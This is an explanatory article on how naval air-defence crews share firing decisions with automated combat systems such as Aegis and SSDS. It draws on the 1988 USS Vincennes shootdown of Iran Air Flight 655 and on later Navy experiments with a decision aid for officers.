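# Human authority and safety standards for AI decision support in military air defence

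## How naval air defence works and where people decide

Air defence means detecting aircraft, missiles and drones, judging which are dangerous, and stopping those before they reach a ship, base or city. Software does a large part of this work. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air-defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) report that 89 states operate such systems. According to them, the most widespread type is the close-in weapon, a fast-reacting mount that protects a single warship at short range.

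*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) traces American computerised air defence to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the fear of atomic attack. In the late 1950s the United States fielded SAGE, a network that turned repeated radar reports into tracks (running estimates of each object's position, speed and identity) and showed operators which defences could reach each object. The Navy began a smaller version for its task forces in 1956. The first shipboard programs mostly did bookkeeping while operators plotted tracks by hand, and *Ship Self-Defense System Architecture* (Norcutt, 2001) records that accuracy depended on the operators' "interest, dexterity, and energy level". By the late 1960s better sensors were producing more tracks than people could maintain by hand, so designers automated the plotting.

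The software on some warships can run the whole sequence from first detection to firing. The crew sets beforehand how much of that sequence the software is allowed to run. Much of the argument about human authority in air defence concerns how much control that choice gives people once an attack has begun.

### The people in the combat information centre

A warship's combat system links its sensors, computers, displays and weapons. The crew operates it from the combat information centre, which the Royal Navy calls the operations room. The commanding officer is accountable for every weapon the ship fires, but a watch officer runs the fight when the commanding officer is absent. The US Navy calls this watch officer the tactical action officer, and the Royal Navy calls them the principal warfare officer. Identification operators work out what each track is, electronic warfare operators listen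 for radar signals from aircraft and missiles, and missile operators prepare and launch the weapons.

Several levels of command set the authority to fire, mostly before anything appears on a screen. Governments and senior commanders issue rules of engagement, the conditions under which a force may use its weapons. The commander of a group of ships sets a warning state. The captain tells the watch officer which cases to handle alone. A US Navy training text, *Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*, puts the reader in the role of a tactical action officer at two in the morning, off a hostile coast, with hostilities officially "probable". The officer reports the first contact to the captain, and the scenario includes no second call. When the approaching aircraft's radar switches from searching to following a single target, the officer judges under the rules of engagement that it intends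 to attack, picks a missile, informs the group's air-defence commander and authorises "batteries release".

Crews can also delegate to the software. *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) retells a fictional night battle from a planning document for the Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS), which the US Navy developed for its amphibious ships and aircraft carriers. Before the attack, the tactical action officers enter their engagement rules, following the group commander's instructions. They approve the first engagements one by one, then let the system fire automatically for the last. One ship outside the data network survives because its system launches a missile unprompted. Engineers wrote the story to explain what they wanted to build, so it describes intended use and isn't evidence of how crews behave.

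### One missile, from detection to assessment

A destroyer may have to defend itself against a cruise missile flying just above the sea. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a U.S. Department of Defense specification for ships' manuals, divides that defence into detection, tracking and identification, threat evaluation and the matching of threats with weapons, and engagement and its assessment.

**Detection.** The radar receives echoes from the missile and from waves, rain, birds and coastline. Software discards the weak or implausible ones. Sometimes the first warning comes from a receiver that picks up the attacker's radar. Software then matches the signal against a stored library and displays its bearing but not its range. At this stage the crew mostly prepares the system, for example by choosing radar modes and the sectors to search.

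**Tracking.** A single echo is little evidence of a real target, so a surveillance system waits for several before it declares a track. *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* (Thomas, Bailey and colleagues, 2001) gives four contacts in seven radar sweeps as a typical requirement. The software then repeatedly predicts the target's position, compares the prediction with a new radar measurement and corrects its estimate. For example, if the last estimate put a missile at 20,000 metres, closing at 300 metres per second, the software predicts a distance of 18,800 metres four seconds later. If the radar then measures 18,900 metres and the software gives that measurement 40 per cent of the weight, the corrected estimate is 18,840 metres. The usual method, the Kalman filter, recalculates the weight at each update from the uncertainty of the prediction and of the measurement.

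Making the estimate respond faster to new data also makes it noisier, while smoothing it makes it lag. Thomas and colleagues describe a bad case with weaving missiles, where a filter that assumes straight flight keeps moving the track away from the ship after the missile has turned back towards it. Operators can drop false tracks and merge duplicates, but nobody could calculate these estimates by hand for dozens of objects.

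**Identification.** The combat system sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. A missing answer does not prove that an aircraft is hostile. The transponder may be broken or wrongly set or, as Thomas and colleagues note, a friendly aircraft may be flying through a region where radio signals fade. SSDS therefore queries a target again just before engaging it. Its designers aimed for at least three queries "when sufficient time exists", spaced so that they could not all fall within one fade. Identification operators add information the software may lack, such as flight schedules, replies to radio warnings and knowledge of normal local traffic.

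Ships and aircraft share tracks by radio over tactical data links. The main one in NATO forces is Link 16 (also called TADIL-J), which a U.S. Navy budget document lists as one of two ways SSDS works with other units. The other is the Cooperative Engagement Capability, which shares the radar measurements themselves, so a ship can launch a missile at a target it cannot detect (National Research Council, *Network-Centric Naval Forces*, 2000). Sharing data can also spread mistakes. Norcutt calls the accuracy and consistency of data between ships poor on Link 11, an older link for which operators entered data by hand.

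**Threat evaluation and weapon assignment.** Threat evaluation means judging which tracks are dangerous and ranking them by urgency. Software can rank them by speed, heading, time to arrival and how close each will pass, while the watch officer compares the ranking with everything else known about the situation. Weapon assignment means choosing which weapon should engage which threat, and when. This calculation grows quickly as the number of threats and weapons increases. SSDS deliberately uses a slow-responding filter for this step, because a fast-responding one would keep switching weapons between targets.

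**Firing and assessment.** The computer works out where an interceptor can meet the missile and points the launcher or the guidance radar. Then either a person orders the launch or the computer launches automatically under a rule entered earlier. Afterwards the crew looks for confirmation of a hit, such as the track falling into the sea or the attacker's radar going quiet. If the missile is still flying, the ship has to assign another weapon with less time than before.

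### Rules, optimisation and machine learning

People use "AI" for at least three kinds of software used in or proposed for this sequence, and each fails in a different way.

Fixed rules are the oldest form of decision support. *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) gives a sample set for the Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS). The system automatically fires up to two Rolling Airframe Missiles, a short-range defensive weapon, at an air track if a radar is tracking it, its identity is no better than "unknown", it flies at 500 knots or more, and it has given one invalid reply to an encrypted military identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The sample rule for the ship's Phalanx gun doesn't require an invalid reply. The system only recommends using decoys, and an officer must approve. The sample leaves altitude and closest approach blank, though an operator could fill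 them in. The Aegis combat system on American cruisers and destroyers has similar if-then rules, which its crews call doctrine statements. Anyone can read such a rule and work out what it will do, but it fails when an object that its writers didn't anticipate meets the conditions.

Optimisation software searches many possible answers for the one that scores best on a measure its designers chose, such as the expected number of missiles destroyed. The related Kalman filter gives the most precise estimate of any linear method, provided its models of the target and the sensor are right. If the problem is badly stated, either method can give a poor answer even when it works as designed.

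In machine learning, engineers fit the software's behaviour to example data instead of writing out the criteria. A classifier might learn from thousands of labelled radar recordings to distinguish birds from drones. Engineers find its errors by testing, but tests can miss important cases. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense who favours these methods, described AI-enabled functions in 2021 as the next advance on existing weapons and warned of AI's "brittleness" in unexpected conditions. The word "automatic" in accounts of Aegis or SSDS from earlier decades therefore does not imply machine learning. The SSDS functions that Prengaman and Thomas describe use thresholds, filters and rules that engineers specified.

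### In the loop and on the loop

A system has a human in the loop when it cannot fire until a person approves the engagement. It has a human on the loop when it can fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The sample SSDS rules include both arrangements, since the decoys wait for approval and the missiles do not. Work writes that Aegis and the Army's Patriot have an automatic mode for raids that would overwhelm their operators, and that the crew can quickly take back control.

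Writers draw the boundary between "in the loop" and "on the loop" in different places. Bode and Watts set out five levels of human control. At the highest, people deliberate about a specific target. At the next three, in descending order, they choose from a list of targets the software offers, approve a target it has picked, or have only a time-limited veto. At the lowest, the software attacks with no human involvement. Bode and Watts count approval of a machine-selected target as "on the loop" because the person is reacting to the machine's choice. The definitions above count it as "in the loop" because they depend on what happens if the officer does nothing. A system that needs approval will not fire, but one the officer can only veto will.

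### The time available

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the Earth's curve hides a low missile until it is close. A standard approximation gives the distance in kilometres at which radar and target come into view of each other:

d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the target in metres. For a radar at 25 metres and a missile at 4 metres, d is 4.12 × (5 + 2), or about 29 kilometres. A missile at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that in 96 seconds. At 900 metres per second it needs 32. Prengaman and colleagues start from a shorter horizon of 10 nautical miles and get 20 seconds for a supersonic missile, and a budget document from the U.S. Navy gives less than 30. Height is the remedy where it is available. By the same formula a radar aircraft at 6,000 metres has the missile above its horizon at more than 300 kilometres,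 which is a good reason to want its data over a link.

The crew does not get all of those seconds, because collecting radar contacts and flying the interceptor out to the missile both take time. One of the search radars that Thomas and colleagues describe returns to the same target every four seconds. At that rate, the fourth contact comes at least 12 seconds after the first, or 24 seconds if it comes only on the seventh sweep. For illustration, suppose the interceptor averages 700 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound, and must meet the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship.

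| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From horizon to ship | 96 s | 32 s |
| From horizon to 5 km from the ship | 79 s | 26 s |
| Latest launch, allowing 7 s of interceptor flight | 72 s | 19 s |
| Left after 12 s of track formation | 60 s | 7 s |
| Left after 24 s of track formation | 48 s | none |

Identification, aiming and launch must also fit into the time shown in the last two rows. Prengaman and colleagues give 15 seconds as the typical time for a manual decision. There is enough time for that against the slower missile, but not against the faster one unless the track forms sooner. SSDS can in some cases declare a track after one to three contacts by using radars that measure closing speed directly. If it needs two contacts, four seconds apart, about 15 seconds remain against the faster missile, which is just enough for a manual decision and leaves no time for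 anything else.

Allowing for a second shot leaves less time to launch the first. If the crew wants five seconds to see whether the first interceptor has hit before launching another, it must launch the first by about 55 seconds against the slower missile. Against the faster one, it would have to launch before the target came over the horizon.

Crews need those extra shots because a single interceptor is rarely reliable enough. Prengaman and colleagues give the probability of defeating one threat with M engagements as 1 − (1 − Pₑ)ᴹ, where Pₑ is the chance that one engagement succeeds. The probability of stopping all N missiles in a raid is that figure raised to the power N. With Pₑ at 0.8, a ship stops all of a four-missile raid 41 per cent of the time if it fires one shot per missile, and 97 per cent of the time if it fires three. These figures are optimistic because the formula treats the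 shots as independent, whereas a decoy or manoeuvre that defeats one interceptor may well defeat the next. Crews are still under pressure to decide quickly, since every few seconds spent on a decision can leave time for one fewer shot. The National Academies' *C4ISR for Future Naval Strike Groups* (2006) likewise counts the time to pass information and reach a decision as part of the engagement cycle for a whole force.

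### Close-in guns and choices made in seconds

Automatic firing was adopted first, and most fully, in the last layer of defence. Whitely links its development to three attacks: the sinking of the Israeli destroyer Eilat by anti-ship missiles in 1967, the loss of HMS Sheffield off the Falklands in 1982, and the missile strike on the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf in 1987, when the United States was not at war. The United States responded to the sinking of the Eilat with Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, the Navy tested it at sea in 1977 and production began in 1978. Phalanx automatically searches for, evaluates, tracks and fires at targets, assesses the result and ceases fire. The U.S. Navy calls it the only deployed close-in weapon that can perform every step from search to kill assessment on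 its own.

On 30 January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun against a Houthi missile over the Red Sea. Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* (CNN) reports that the missile came within about a mile of the ship. American destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. A defence official quoted in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) would not explain why the ship had used the gun when it carried longer-range missiles. A missile one nautical mile away would reach the ship in about six seconds at 300 metres per second, or about two seconds at 900 metres per second. If the gun could fire only after someone had read a display and pressed a key, it would usually fire too late.

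The harder case is at longer range, where a person must still approve the shot but has only seconds to do so. The system cannot fire without that approval, so Bode and Watts overstate the problem a little when they argue that approval shrinks in practice to a time-limited veto. But they are right to ask that operators know how the system selects targets, understand the situation around the ship, and be able to question the system's proposals. Training can teach operators how the system selects targets, and an officer who has followed the track from the start may understand the situation. Questioning a proposal takes time, however, and in seven seconds an officer can consult little besides the system's own display. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it fails to flag, makes such questioning harder still.

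The SSDS design depends on that check. Prengaman and colleagues list how often the Navy's ship-defence specialists would tolerate each kind of false action. They would accept one false alert in 24 hours and one false recommendation to engage in *x* hours, where *x* is classified. The interval rises to 10*x* hours for automatic fire by the Phalanx and 100*x* hours for normal automatic missile launches. Recommendations can rest on weaker evidence because a person is supposed to catch the bad ones. If that person has no time to look, the weaker standard is the only safeguard left. These thresholds are based on track quality, which measures how likely it is that a track corresponds to a real object. It doesn't measure whose object it is, so an airliner can have excellent track quality.

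Work would put the human decision earlier, at the point where someone activates an automatic system for a defined situation. This is sensible because officers who write engagement rules in advance have time to consult the captain, check the air corridors and debate the speed limit, which they cannot do with a missile 20 kilometres away. But they cannot know which aircraft will be in the air when the system is used. With SSDS, they must choose how to balance speed against the risk of a false engagement. When the response is set to "Sensitive", the system fires on a less certain track, which gains seconds but slightly raises that risk.

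## USS Vincennes, 1988, and the firing rules in Aegis

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried the Aegis combat system, which lets a crew set the conditions for firing before an attack begins, roughly as Work recommends. The captain decided to fire because of what his crew told him, and no preset rule triggered the launch. The ship's computers, however, held a largely correct record of an airliner in a normal climb.

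### Firing rules written in advance

*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) describes how an Aegis crew prepares its rules. Before a deployment, the crew collects the known characteristics of the aircraft and missiles it may meet. Operators then use a console to enter doctrine statements, which are the system's if-then rules. A statement can test a track's position, altitude, speed, course, how close it will pass, its assigned identity, and its reply to IFF queries. The crew should revise the statements when the ship moves to a region with different threats.

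Real statements are classified, but an invented one, with made-up numbers, might read like this in plain words:

> If an air track's identity is not "friendly", and it is inbound, within 15 nautical miles, below 3,000 feet and faster than 550 knots, and it has given no valid reply to a military IFF query, then assign a missile to it and launch.

Whoever activates this rule makes a decision about every aircraft that will meet it, including those that have not yet taken off. Flight 655 would not have met it, because the airliner was above 11,000 feet and flying at less than 400 knots when it came within 15 miles. If the crew had left out the altitude and speed conditions, the airliner would have met all the others, and the system would have fired at it without any malfunction.

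The crew also chooses how much the system does automatically. In the most manual setting, a person picks the track and orders each engagement. With more automation, the software sorts the tracks and selects a weapon, but the crew is still in the loop. In the automatic mode often called Auto-Special, the crew is only on the loop, and the system launches by itself at any track that meets an active statement.

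According to Montgomery, US Navy crews normally stop the sequence before the end by writing a pause for human approval into the doctrine statements. On today's ships, a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch can also disable the vertical missile launchers. The Vincennes had older launchers, but its crew similarly combined automation with restraint. On 3 July, one of its two Phalanx guns was out of order, and the crew had set the other to automatic with "hold fire" on.

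Aegis operators whom Montgomery interviewed gave two reasons for keeping the pause. They thought a commanding officer should make any decision to kill. They also did not trust the system enough, partly because they did not fully understand how their doctrine statements interacted. The effect of a single statement is easy to predict, but a ship may have many active at once.

Montgomery herself thinks the pause is becoming too dangerous. Her paper opens with a fictional attack on the destroyer USS Nitze, whose crew has less than five seconds to respond to supersonic missiles. The crew loses the ship because a person has to approve the launch. She calls Aegis "narrow AI", but her definition covers any machine that can accomplish complex goals, including one that only follows written rules.

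### The fight with the gunboats

The Vincennes reached the Persian Gulf in late May 1988, near the end of the Iran-Iraq War. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), from the Navy inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, describes what the ship's officers knew. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft shared. In April, Iranian fighters had taken off from there during a battle with American ships. Commanders had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and the officers also remembered the missile strike on USS Stark the year before.

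On the morning of 3 July the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery reported armed Iranian boats near merchant ships. At 9:45 Iranian time the crew of the Vincennes's helicopter reported that one of the boats had fired at them. Captain Will Rogers took his ship north at high speed, asked for permission to engage the boats, and opened fire at 10:13.

Fogarty accepted that the boats had been closing on the American ships. A 1993 article from the U.S. Naval Institute disputes this, placing the Vincennes inside Iranian territorial waters from about 10:10. It cites Admiral William Crowe, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who told Congress in 1992 that the boats turned towards the cruiser at 10:12. Rogers had received permission to fire a minute earlier. The helicopter pilot had also admitted under oath that he flew closer to the boats than the four-mile minimum in his orders.

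Rogers always denied that he had entered Iranian waters. However, in *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the head of the Navy's own history office, states that Rogers had, and that the Navy at first kept this out of the published investigation. Later accounts of the decision stress how few minutes Rogers had, but according to the U.S. Naval Institute article, he had spent half an hour heading towards the fight at top speed. By the time he fired at Flight 655, his ship was one mile from the centre of the airliner's assigned route.

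### Seven minutes

Flight 655 took off at 10:17, 27 minutes late. The Vincennes's radar detected it at 47 nautical miles, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. He was following a standing instruction, which the published investigation omits. The airliner's transponder was sending code 6760 in Mode III, a mode that civil aircraft use but military aircraft can use too. The Vincennes reported the track to other ships over the Link 11 data link as number 4474.

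At 10:18 the petty officer who supervised identification looked for the flight in an airline schedule. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) says the petty officer ruled out Flight 655 because it was late. Cox adds that the room was dark and that a difference in time zones confused the search. At about the same time, the aircraft's track number changed from 4474 to 4131 because the Vincennes's system adopted the number that the frigate USS Sides was using for the same aircraft.

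The warnings began at 10:19 on the military distress frequency and at 10:20 on the civil one. They addressed an "unidentified Iranian aircraft" or "unknown aircraft" and gave its course and speed, but nobody answered. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency, because he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two sets of controllers. The U.S. Naval Institute article cites a later Navy report, which found that all but one of the warnings could have been meant for another aircraft. The USS Sides sent the exception 40 seconds before the Vincennes fired.

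Also at 10:20, the identification supervisor saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with the code 1100, which American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and another sailor labelled the track "F-14" on the large screens in front of Rogers.

The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The supervisor had read it on a separate IFF indicator, which displayed replies from a selected area that he had to move by hand to follow a target. He had selected the airliner at take-off and did not move the area for almost 90 seconds, so the indicator still covered the airfield after the airliner had flown on. Atmospheric conditions that morning were also carrying signals unusually far. The main Aegis record, which ties each reply to a track, contained only the civil code.

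During the same minute a shell jammed in the forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots so that its other gun could fire at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell to the floor of the combat information centre.

At 10:21 the air-warfare officer sitting beside Rogers told the admiral commanding the force that an F-14 was approaching and that the ship would engage it at 20 miles unless it turned away. The admiral agreed on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first, but he had no live data link to check the identification. Another officer jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

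The aircraft reached 20 miles at 10:22, and Rogers held fire because his crew had not detected a fighter's radar. In interviews with Dotterway, Rogers said he asked about track 4474 at this point, not knowing that the aircraft's track number had changed. Someone replied that track 4474 was descending at about 450 knots. By then 4474 belonged to a different aircraft, which Rogers later identified as a US Navy A-6 attack jet.

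At 10:23 the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept the track picture up to date, began calling out the aircraft's range whenever the voice circuit was free. Once it was within 15 miles, he also reported that it was losing height, and the air-warfare officer passed this to Rogers as fact. Rogers turned the firing key at about 10:24. The missile supervisor asked for confirmation of the order, received it and pressed the button that authorised firing. Two missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship.

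The tapes from the ship's computers record a different flight from the one that many of the operators described:

| Iranian time | Range (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude and speed | Altitude some operators remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 ft, 232 knots | – |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 ft, 334 knots | 9,000 ft |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 ft, 353 knots | 8,000 ft, descending |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 ft, 360 knots | 9,000 to 10,500 ft; others recalled a descent |
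| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 ft, 371 knots | 7,700 or 11,000 ft (at 15 miles) |
| 10:24, launch | 10 | 12,950 ft, 385 knots | 6,000 to 10,000 ft |
| 10:24, impact | 8 | 13,500 ft, 383 knots | 7,000 to 7,800 ft |

The public first heard the crew's version of events. Crowe announced that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The investigation found that the aircraft had been climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed.

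### The view from USS Sides

The Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and exchanged tracks with it over Link 11. Its captain, then-Commander David Carlson, heard the contact described as an F-14 and asked whether it was emitting radar signals, which it was not. He had his crew point a missile-guidance radar at it, which usually made Iranian military aircraft turn for home, but the contact flew on.

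Carlson decided that the aircraft was not a threat. It was slow, climbing, emitting nothing and well within range of his missiles, and he knew of no case in which an F-14 had attacked a ship. By his own account in the U.S. Naval Institute article, which agrees with what Fogarty recorded, he still thought the aircraft was an F-14 when he judged it harmless, and he blamed himself afterwards for not questioning the label. Cox writes instead that Carlson assessed it to be a civilian airliner.

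Some of Carlson's crew read the aircraft's transponder code and recognised the kind of flight that carried pilgrims to Mecca. Two of them said they told their ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing this. Carlson learned of the identification only after the Vincennes had fired its missiles.

When Carlson heard the Vincennes announce that it would fire, he went through his reasoning again and wondered what he had missed. He had read the aircraft correctly, but the cruiser had Aegis and an intelligence team, so he concluded that Rogers "must know something I don't know" and did not send his own assessment. His mistake resembles automation bias, though he trusted the other crew as much as its equipment. The mistake on the Vincennes does not, because officers there believed what a colleague said over the correct figures on their own consoles.

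The comparison is not quite fair to Rogers. Carlson was not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was heading towards the Vincennes but was going to pass his ship, so he could wait at less risk. Still, his crew had the same few minutes and simpler equipment, and some of them could identify the flight from the available data.

Most of the checks the two ships made could not have distinguished an airliner from an attacker. Airliners don't normally carry a receiver that would warn them of a missile-guidance radar, so the lack of a reaction meant little. Silence on the distress frequencies was just as ambiguous. None of the American ships detected the Airbus's weather radar, but the absence of a radar signal did not rule out an F-14, which can fly with its radar off. The steady climb was better evidence that the aircraft was an airliner, as was the civil code, though it was weaker than the climb. Fogarty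 called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude, so he would have had to read it on the small console display, which he usually left to operators with more practice.

### What the Navy concluded

Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed and that no maintenance fault had contributed. Engineers at a Navy laboratory found from the tapes that the aircraft had climbed continuously and transmitted a civil code, and testimony from Sides supported this. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his combat system. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* had reported the same emphasis from leaks before the Navy published anything.

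Rogers had reorganised his crew for the Gulf. He moved his most experienced air-defence officer, who also had to talk to headquarters by radio, to the seat beside him. A less experienced officer, who had not finished qualifying, took over coordinating the ship's own air defence. Fogarty thought this left the new coordinator acting largely as a console operator. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, added that the change removed a check on the reports reaching the captain. Crist also pointed out that the officer beside Rogers could have seen the climb by glancing at his own console. The officer testified that he had "no reason to doubt" the sailors who told him otherwise.

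Even so, Fogarty concluded that nobody had been negligent and that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. Crist censured the air-warfare officer, but Crowe objected and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the censure withdrawn.

The finding that Aegis worked as designed does not mean that it was designed well for the people using it. Fogarty himself recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a mode in which the IFF indicator would follow the selected track. Crowe said that Aegis had never been meant to identify types of aircraft and that this remained a matter for human judgement, but he too wanted more work on the displays. The section on the ship's combat systems doctrine is blank in the published investigation, so the public record does not show which doctrine statements were active that morning.

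### Stress, or the design of the displays

The tapes and the testimony differed so much that Fogarty asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. They proposed "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is already sure what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief. On this reading, the tactical information coordinator believed the aircraft was an F-14 from the moment he heard about the Mode II reply, and then perceived the attack he expected.

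Expectation probably explains why so few people questioned the label. It explains the reported descent less well, because it would fit almost any misreading. Fogarty also suggested simpler explanations, such as that the coordinator might have called out only the range, which others took for altitude, or confused the two figures on his display. Fogarty traced one remembered altitude, 7,800 feet, to the airliner's height 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell towards the sea. At least some of the crew may therefore have mixed up what they saw before the launch with what they saw afterwards.

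Rogers blamed the track number, and the published timeline supports part of his account. At 10:22 an operator on the Vincennes selected track 4474 for five seconds and would have seen an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members remembered the approaching aircraft flying at 445 or 450 knots, and the ship's report after the shooting also gave 445. The airliner never exceeded 385 knots in the recorded data, so those speeds fit the distant jet far better.

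Dotterway, an Air Force captain writing a master's thesis, compared the recorded data statistically with the crew's recollections. She concluded that the comparison supported Rogers on both the number and the presence of a second aircraft, and that stress mattered less than Fogarty thought. She thought the main failure was that the ship's procedures did not force anyone to notice that the crew was confusing two aircraft. However, her evidence about what Rogers asked came from Rogers himself, four years after the event. Cox later told the story of the reassigned number as established fact.

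Fogarty found no "track crossover", by which he meant that number 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once. An officer could still have used the old number, 4474, and received correct information about the wrong aircraft.

The U.S. Naval Institute article objects that Rogers had announced his intention to fire before the aircraft reached 20 miles, so an answer he received at 20 miles can't have caused it. The announcement did come first, but he then held fire for more than a minute, and the answer could have influenced his final decision. The timing of the later reports is a bigger problem. The system dropped track 4474 by 10:23:45 at the latest, forty seconds after the operator looked at it. Crowe put the coordinator's reports of a descent after that time, and the coordinator remembered giving them with ranges of 11, 10 and 9 miles. An aircraft more than 100 miles away cannot account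 for those reports. The reassigned number may well explain the wrong speed and the first mention of a descent, but the crew must have had some other reason to keep reporting one.

Senior officers also disagreed about whether the errors changed the outcome. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, arguing that without the F-14 label the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that Crowe said at a news conference that Rogers never received clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight.

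Rogers's decision to wait at 20 miles supports Crist's view, since it suggests that further evidence could still have changed his mind. But if Crowe was right, better displays would have made little difference. The standing instruction to treat the track as an assumed enemy already required the airliner to show that it wasn't hostile, and its pilot probably didn't know he was being challenged. In that case, the standing instruction would have exercised human authority in advance, even though a person still turned the key to fire.

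Carlucci promised psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Fogarty had asked for a study of how stress affects crews on Aegis ships, and the Navy later funded experiments on officers using decision aids. None of Fogarty's recommendations dealt with the reuse of track numbers.

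## Experiments on officers using decision aids

Officers aboard USS Stark judged an approaching Iraqi jet to be harmless, and it hit the ship with two missiles. Officers aboard USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake and judged an airliner to be an attacker. According to *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996), the two cases led the US Navy to set up its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme. Simply teaching crews to fire sooner or wait longer could easily have made one mistake more likely while preventing the other, so the researchers tried to help officers distinguish hostile aircraft from harmless ones, through training and a new decision aid.

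### What went wrong without an aid

The researchers began by watching experienced officers work through simulated air-defence scenarios using ships' existing displays. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) lists the officers' mistakes. Officers mixed up track numbers, for example recalling 7003 as 7033. They remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, or one flying away as approaching. They attached an earlier event or warning to the wrong track, and some kept their first assessment of a track whatever they learned later.

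Each of these errors also appears in at least one account of the Vincennes incident. The simulator scenarios were deliberately stressful, with many ambiguous tracks and little time, so the tests can't separate the effects of stress from those of poor displays. But the officers in the simulator made these errors without being in danger, so fear of being hit is a weaker explanation for the Vincennes crew's mistakes.

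Judging whether an aircraft is a threat is difficult partly because the same data can fit several explanations. Hutchins and colleagues count about twelve relevant variables, and two or three are rarely enough to make the judgment. Officers generally don't regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and worry more about one below 10,000, but many aircraft fly in between. Flight 655 was between those altitudes for its last two minutes. Its altitude at any one moment therefore proved little, but the change over several minutes showed a steady climb. Officers had to remember the earlier altitudes because their displays showed only the current one.

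Morrison and colleagues also cite an analysis of how officers reach decisions. In 87 per cent of the exchanges in which officers assessed a situation, they matched it to a pattern they already knew. In 12 per cent, they constructed a story to explain what they saw. After assessing a situation, they chose their response 94 per cent of the time by recognising which tactic the rules of engagement called for. The designers built parts of the display to support each of these habits.

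### The TADMUS display

*Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes the prototype, which the commanding officer and the tactical action officer used beside their normal screens. One panel showed the selected track's history as a line graph of altitude against distance from the ship, so an officer could see at a glance whether the aircraft had been climbing or descending. The panel also showed how far the aircraft's weapons might reach and how far the ship's own could.

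A panel called "basis for assessment" listed the evidence for and against each explanation of a track's behaviour, and the assumptions an officer would have to accept. For instance, the officer might have to assume that an aircraft was carrying a weapon to treat it as a threat, and could then send a friendly aircraft to check. For Flight 655, the evidence against an attack would have included the climb and the civil transponder code. The military transponder reply that started the F-14 report might not have appeared, because the main Aegis record never linked it to the airliner.

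A third panel, the response manager, showed the actions the ship's orders prescribed, such as sending a warning or preparing decoys. Each action had a bar marking the distances at which it would be useful, and a pointer moved along the scale as the aircraft approached. Other panels compared the track with typical values for threats and harmless aircraft, and ranked all the tracks that needed attention. The software used preset ranges and criteria, so it belongs with the older rule-based systems rather than with machine learning.

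The designers wanted a status display, which shows users what is known and why it matters, rather than a command display, which shows them what to do. But the prototype mixed the two. It labelled each track a threat or a non-threat, and the response manager prompted officers to act, but officers could always call up the data behind the label.

### Eight teams, with and without the aid

Morrison and colleagues tested an early version with eight expert Navy teams, concentrating on the commanding officer and the tactical action officer. Each team completed four simulated peacekeeping missions, two with its usual displays alone and two with the prototype added. The researchers varied the order, trained everyone on both setups and ran two practice scenarios first.

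At set points in each mission, the researchers asked the officers which tracks mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the aid named significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through the missions, but not near the end, when the dangerous tracks may have become obvious even without the aid. They were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. Observers checked once a minute whether the officers were attending to the aid, and found that they were in 66 per cent of checks. The officers rated its usefulness at an average of 5.97 out of 7.

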